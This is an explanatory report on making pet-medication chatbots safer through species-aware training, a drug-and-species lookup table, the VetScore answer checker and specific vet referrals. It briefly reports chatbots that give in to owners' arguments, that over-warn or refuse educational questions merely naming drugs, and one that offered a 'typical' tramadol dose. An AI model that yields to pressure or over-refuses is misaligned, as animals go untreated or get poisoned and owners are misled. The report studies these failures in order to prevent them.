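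A training set for drug safety could include questions that differ only in the species, where the right answer is a dose for a child, a different dose for a dog and a warning for a cat. The set would also need treatments that are safe for an animal but not for a person, or the model might learn to warn against everything. Researchers would have to test the model on drugs that were not in the training set to find out whether it had learned to check the species.

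### A fixed table of drugs and species

A separate program can check a table of drugs and species whenever an owner asks about a medicine. For "How much Panadol can I give my limping cat?", it could work like this:

1. The program matches "Panadol" to paracetamol.
2. It looks for the species and finds "cat". If the owner had not mentioned one, it would ask.
3. It looks up paracetamol for cats and finds the entry "never".
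4. It tells the owner not to give any, and to call a vet or a poison line at once if the cat has already had some.
5. It searches the model's draft for a dose of paracetamol and blocks the draft if it finds one.

The program would normally also ask for the animal's breed and weight before allowing a dose. It can skip those questions here because no dose is safe for any cat, and asking them would only delay an owner whose cat had already swallowed a tablet. For ivermectin in a collie, it would need the dose and the result of the genetic test. For a dog with a prescription, it could also calculate the dose from the dog's weight, which would prevent a misplaced decimal point.

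Another advantage of the table over the model is that an owner cannot change its entries by arguing. The entry for cats stays the same even if the owner insists that a children's doctor approved the dose. The owner could still get around it by claiming that the patient is a child.

In *MedGuardBench* (2026), a test of medication safety for people, removing the patient's details hardly changed a medically trained model's accuracy. This suggests that its training had taught it about drugs but not to check them against the patient, which is a reason not to leave that check to the model.

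A table covering 1,000 drugs and 10 species would need 10,000 entries, which vets would have to keep up to date. Developers could start with the drugs that owners ask about most and those that are most dangerous. A program that uses the table must never treat a missing entry as permission to give the drug. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) describes a similar program for human over-the-counter medicines. It extracts the drug, dose and time from a question and checks them against rules from official labels. Besides "yes" and "no", it has separate results for missing information, a question it cannot read and a drug with no matching rule. If an owner asked about giving a parrot an unlisted drug, a veterinary version could reply that it has no safe dose on record.

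Owners misspell brand names, and companies sometimes sell different products under similar names. For example, Panadol's only active drug is paracetamol, while Panadol Extra also contains caffeine. If the program does not recognise a name, it should prompt the owner for the ingredients listed on the packet.

For a combination product, the program has to check every ingredient and apply the strictest result, so that it blocks a tablet of tramadol and paracetamol for a cat even if tramadol alone is acceptable. It also has to check inactive ingredients, such as the xylitol in some gabapentin liquids, so the table needs entries for products as well as drugs.

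### The cost of over-warning

A simple program that shows a warning whenever a message contains "paracetamol" and "cat" would also warn someone asking whether they can take paracetamol for a headache after their cat kept them awake. *MDIA* (2026), a medical system for people, includes a small table of dangerous combinations, such as loperamide with a fever. It too often refused educational tasks that merely mentioned drug names.

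*MDIA* also cites a 2025 evaluation in Britain's National Health Service, in which a model detected every clinical issue but fully resolved only 46.9%, mainly because it applied guidelines rigidly without considering the patient. A veterinary system could make the same kind of mistake with bromide for an epileptic dog.

Too many warnings could harm more animals than they protect. In the earlier invented example, 100,000 questions led to 100 animals getting a dangerous dose. Suppose 10,000 of those questions are about human medicines that a vet has prescribed, and the chatbot tells all these owners that human medicines are unsafe for pets. If 2% of them stop giving the medicine, 200 animals go without treatment. Missing a few doses is usually less serious than being poisoned, but an animal with epilepsy could start having seizures again.

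Separate entries for "never", "only as prescribed" and "not known" would avoid much of this harm. *MedGuardBench* found that most models also raised fewer unnecessary warnings when they had to check each patient detail in writing before flagging a risk. After release, a developer could ask vets to review a sample of the warnings each month and count the unnecessary ones. Otherwise, nobody may notice them, because an owner who stops a useful drug because of one has no obvious reason to complain.

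### Checking the answer

A program can also check an answer after the model writes it. Kartáč and colleagues designed VetScore to do this for answers that quote their sources. A language model first splits the answer into separate claims. It then gives each claim a harm score from 1 to 5, based on how much damage the claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. Doses and contraindications score 5, while an explanation of how a drug works scores 2. Finally, the model checks whether the quoted text supports each claim.

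The formula for the overall score is

score = (sum of *w*^2.426 over the supported claims) / (sum of *w*^2.426 over all claims)

where *w* is a claim's harm score. With this exponent, if an answer has one claim at each level, the claim with a score of 5 carries half of the total weight.

Suppose a chatbot recommends 10 mg/kg of paracetamol for a cat and adds two remarks about how the drug works. The quoted text supports both remarks but not the dose. The weights are 5^2.426, or about 49.6, for the dose and 2^2.426, or about 5.4, for each remark. The score is

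(5.4 + 5.4) / (49.6 + 5.4 + 5.4) = 0.18

Without weights, the answer would score 0.67, because the source supports two of its three claims.

Ten more supported remarks of the same kind would still raise the score to 0.57, although the dose would be just as dangerous. Kartáč and colleagues also calculate an absolute version, which adds up the weights of the unsupported claims and stays at 49.6 however many harmless remarks the answer contains. For a chatbot, blocking any answer with an unsupported claim that scores 4 or 5 would be safer still.

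To test the method, six practising vets and 12 veterinary students or recent graduates rated 4,068 claims from six models' answers. Three people rated each claim. The table shows how closely several models' ratings matched the human ratings, on a scale where 1 means both ranked the claims in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Model doing the checking | Support | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.80 | 0.73 |
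| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.45 | 0.66 |

MedGemma's medical training did not make it a good checker, though it is also based on an older version of Gemma.

The human raters often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.62 on support and 0.47 on harm. A statistical analysis suggested that some raters were consistently stricter than others, rather than careless. The models' results look better partly because the comparison used combined human ratings, which even out differences in strictness.

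Weighting by harm made little difference to how well the 0-to-1 scores matched the vets' scores, but it helped VetScore find dangerous passages. With the strongest models, VetScore found at least 80% of the passages that human raters judged to contain an unsupported, high-risk claim. Without the harm scores, more than half of the passages it flagged were false alarms.

A source can support a claim that is still wrong for the patient. If the answer to a question about a cat is "The dose is 10 mg/kg every 12 hours" and the quoted text gives that dose for dogs, the checker may find a perfect match. It is more likely to detect the mismatch if it adds the species to the claim before checking it. A claim can also match its source and be wrong because the source is outdated or mistaken.

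VetScore also treats a claim with no quotation as unsupported, so a correct warning never to give a cat paracetamol would get the lowest possible score if the model did not quote a source. A program that deleted unsupported claims could remove the most important sentence in the answer. VetScore would miss omissions too, because it checks only what the model wrote, so an answer about a cat's sore leg that didn't warn against human painkillers could get a perfect score.

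### Which remedy catches which error

The table compares the remedies according to how they work, since no one has tested all of them on the same veterinary questions.

| Error | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Drug-and-species table | VetScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or dog rule applied to a cat | If it finds text about cats | If training covers such cases | Yes, for listed drugs | If the claim mentions the cat |
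| Ignorance of a rare drug or species | If the source covers it | Little help | Can report the gap | Can flag unsupported claims |
| Invented dose | Often | Little help | Yes, for listed drugs | Yes |
| Arithmetic error | No | Little help | Yes, if the program calculates | Sometimes |
| Giving in to the owner | Sometimes | Possibly | Yes, unless the owner changes the species | If the new claim lacks support |
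| Missing warning | If it finds the warning | Could get worse | Yes, for listed drugs | No |
| Over-warning | Sometimes | Could get worse | Depends on the entries | If the false warning lacks support |

The remedies can work together, but their failures may overlap. Suppose a table blocks 80% of 500 dangerous answers, leaving 100. If a checker caught 80% of those, 20 would remain. But the checker would probably do worse on those 100 answers than on the other 400, because the drugs missing from the table would tend to be obscure ones, for which good sources are also scarce.

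Referring owners to a vet or a poison line can cover the cases these remedies miss. A vet can examine the animal, ask what else it takes and notice that the owner has misread the packet. Poison line staff can work out whether a dose is dangerous without an appointment. But a referral protects the animal only if the owner follows it, and some owners cannot afford a consultation. If every answer ends with "ask your vet", owners may also stop noticing the advice when it is urgent.

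A useful referral would therefore be specific. If a cat has swallowed paracetamol, the chatbot should tell the owner to call now, even if the cat seems well, and to have the packet and the cat's weight ready. If the table has no entry for a drug, the chatbot should say so and leave out any "typical" dose, such as the range ChatGPT gave for tramadol, because a dose would let the owner skip the call.
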